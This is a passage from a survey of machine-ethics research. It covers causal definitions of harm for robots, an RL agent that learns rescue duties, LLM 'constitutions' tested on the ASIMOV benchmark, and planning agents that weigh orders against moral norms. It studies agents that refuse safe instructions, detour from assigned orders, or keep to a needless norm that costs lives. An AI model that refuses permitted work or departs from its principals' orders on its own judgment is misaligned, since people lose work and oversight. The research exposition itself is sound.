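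Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict with an extended definition that counts only some of an action's effects, such as the direct effect of the push. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose whichever effects give the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that a single formula can't fit every case. They compare a thief who steals $1, and so prevents a better thief from stealing $2, with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but people tend to judge that the thief did harm and the shooter did not.

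### Did the robot harm her by waiting?

Suppose the robot could block the human but waits, and she falls into the hole. Her utility is 1 if she is safe, 0.6 after a collision and 0 after a fall. The table compares this case with one in which the robot blocks her.

| Test | Robot waits, she falls | Robot blocks, they collide |
|---|---|---|
| severity score | 10 | 4 |
| default action: wait | no harm | no harm |
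| default action: block | harm of 0.6 | no harm |
| default utility: 1 | strict harm | harm, but not strict |
| default utility: 0 | no harm | no harm |

Waiting harms her if *fall* has the label "harm", but merely fails to benefit her if waiting is the default action. In the second case, a rule that forbids only harm would allow the robot to wait. A program that maximises utility minus the penalty would still block her, because blocking her gives her higher utility.

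The choice of default depends on the robot's duties. Richens and colleagues count a doctor who fails to give the required treatment as harming the patient, but not a passing bystander who does nothing, because only the doctor has a duty to treat. Beckers and colleagues have to decide what the person was entitled to expect. They suggest that failing to tip a waiter may harm him in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip, and they consider this flexibility an advantage. It is reasonable for judging past conduct, but a designer can't use either definition to find out whether a robot has a duty to rescue, because the designer has to answer that question before choosing the default.

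The collision in the last column shows that the list of actions matters too. With a default utility of 1, blocking isn't strict harm if the only alternative is to let her fall, but it is if the robot could have shouted a warning in time. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about a self-driving car that swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash. The injured driver claims that he could have avoided both the fence and the crash if the car had alerted him. Whether the car strictly harmed him depends on whether the model includes an alert as an option and whether his claim is true.

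Beckers and colleagues and Richens and colleagues each have a counterexample to the other's definition. In the example from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor prescribes the standard drug to a patient who has a rare and severe allergy to it. If the standard drug is also the default action, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues would compare the drug with no treatment, which correctly counts the prescription as harmful but requires a different default.

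They in turn imagine an officer who doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but the officer still harmed him under the causal definition, because we may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. It is even strict harm, since trying would have left the soldier no worse off.

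The causal definition is also hard to compute, because a program may have to examine many combinations of actions and fixed facts. Beckers and colleagues expect that most models will be small enough that this won't matter. Richens and colleagues disagree, pointing out that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions. For a robot that has to choose within a second, a severity score is much more practical, although it can't distinguish pushing someone from failing to save them.

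### Learning obligations from feedback

Many current robots choose actions using language models or policies learned by trial and error. These systems usually have no table of beliefs for a formula to describe. Some researchers therefore add explicit obligations to a learned policy.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, does this for an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge or drowning in the water below. The agent learns rules that lead from such facts to obligations:

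1. At first the agent has no rule about drowning people, so it ignores one and continues its delivery.
2. A "moral judge" informs it that it had a reason to rescue the person.
3. The agent adds the rule that if someone is in the water, it ought to rescue them.
4. If this duty conflicts with the duty not to push people off the bridge, further feedback teaches the agent which one has priority.

The agent enforces the two duties differently. A filter called a shield can remove any action that would push someone into the water, while a neural network learns how to carry out a rescue. In initial tests of a prototype, the agent learned its obligations from feedback and acted on them. The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the tests didn't measure how well the agent would learn from people who disagree or make mistakes.

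This design keeps explicit obligations and a way of ranking them, but it has no belief operator. The duty to rescue follows from "someone is in the water" rather than "the agent believes that someone is in the water". If the agent mistakes a floating log for a person, it derives a duty to rescue the log, and its rules can't express that the duty came from a mistaken belief.

The priorities are also crude. Dargasz considers that an agent that ranks rescue first arguably reasons soundly if it pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person. But if the rule refers only to the presence of people on the bridge, the agent would reason the same way if it had to push off five. Dargasz discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

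### Robot constitutions in plain English

Language models let people give a robot its rules in ordinary English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind put a list of rules, called a constitution, into the prompt of a model that also receives an image, a description of the situation and an instruction. The model outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, the instruction is for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model labels this a violation and generates an explanation that an unattended stove is a fire hazard, a citation of the relevant rule and a suggestion to turn off the stove first.

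The researchers also generated constitutions automatically, starting with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the photograph. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. Other test questions came from hospital reports of injuries. The resulting benchmark, ASIMOV, has almost three million instructions, but only 1,140 labels from human voters.

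With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with human judgements about whether an instruction was undesirable 84.3% of the time. This alignment rate was higher than with no constitution or one written by people. Automatic revision raised the rate for one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. Newer models may do better, but at 84.3% a robot would still misjudge about one instruction in six on this test. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the errors are refusals of safe instructions, such as wiping a table, or acceptance of dangerous ones, such as swinging a chainsaw.

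A constitution keeps the prohibitions, but the model that applies them has neither an obligation operator nor explicit beliefs. This lets the rules cover situations that nobody has formalised, and a contradiction between two of them doesn't make every action provably permitted. People can also read and edit the rules.

A model checker cannot show that the model will apply a rule in every situation. The model's explanation about the fire hazard looks like a belief, but nothing guarantees that this belief produced the answer. The check also blurs the difference between ⟨a⟩*harm* (some outcome of a is harmful) and [a]*harm* (every outcome of a is harmful). An unattended stove might cause a fire but usually doesn't, so the model has to set its own threshold for how much risk counts as a violation.

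### When a duty conflicts with an order

A robot may also meet a moral duty while carrying out an order. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five planning programs (not language models) in a simulated search and rescue. Each has an order to save one particular victim but may come across others on the way. Entering a hazard zone violates a norm.

The most elaborate program, called "dutiful", makes a detour to another victim only if the detour is allowed, increases utility, and leaves enough time to save the assigned victim. The utilitarian-deontic program omits the condition about the assigned victim. The utilitarian program omits that condition and also ignores the norm, except that exposure to hazards lowers the utility it calculates. The deontic program obeys the norm but makes no detours, and the amoral program just follows its order.

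The researchers ran all five on 1,000 random maps of 20 × 20 squares, each with five victims. They did this once with a time penalty for entering hazard zones and once without. The table gives the results without the penalty.

| Program | Makes detours | Avoids hazard zones | Saves the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| amoral | no | no | 100% |
| utilitarian | yes | no | 63.3% |
| deontic | no | yes | 81.1% |
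| utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | 50.7% |
| dutiful | yes, if it can still carry out the order | yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful program also saved more people overall than the utilitarian-deontic one, averaging 1.54 per map compared with 1.36. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute this to its commitment to the order, but part of the advantage probably comes from looking further ahead. The utilitarian-deontic program's calculation ends when the robot picks up the new victim, so it adds 50 points for the pickup but doesn't count the assigned victim's death if that happens later. The consequence engine made the same kind of mistake when it sent the robot to the far corner. A program that calculated the consequences of the whole mission might save more people without any separate duty to obey.

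These programs express obligations as conditions and preferences between states but have no belief operator. The conditions refer to the actual state of the map, so the tests don't cover a program that wrongly believes it has enough time for a detour.

The results also show that a badly chosen label can reduce the number of victims saved. With the time penalty, avoiding hazard zones helped the deontic program, which saved 81.3% of assigned victims, compared with 72.6% for the amoral one. Without the penalty, entering a hazard zone harmed no one but still counted as a violation. The deontic and dutiful programs continued to avoid the zones and failed to save about 19% of the assigned victims, while the amoral program saved all of them.
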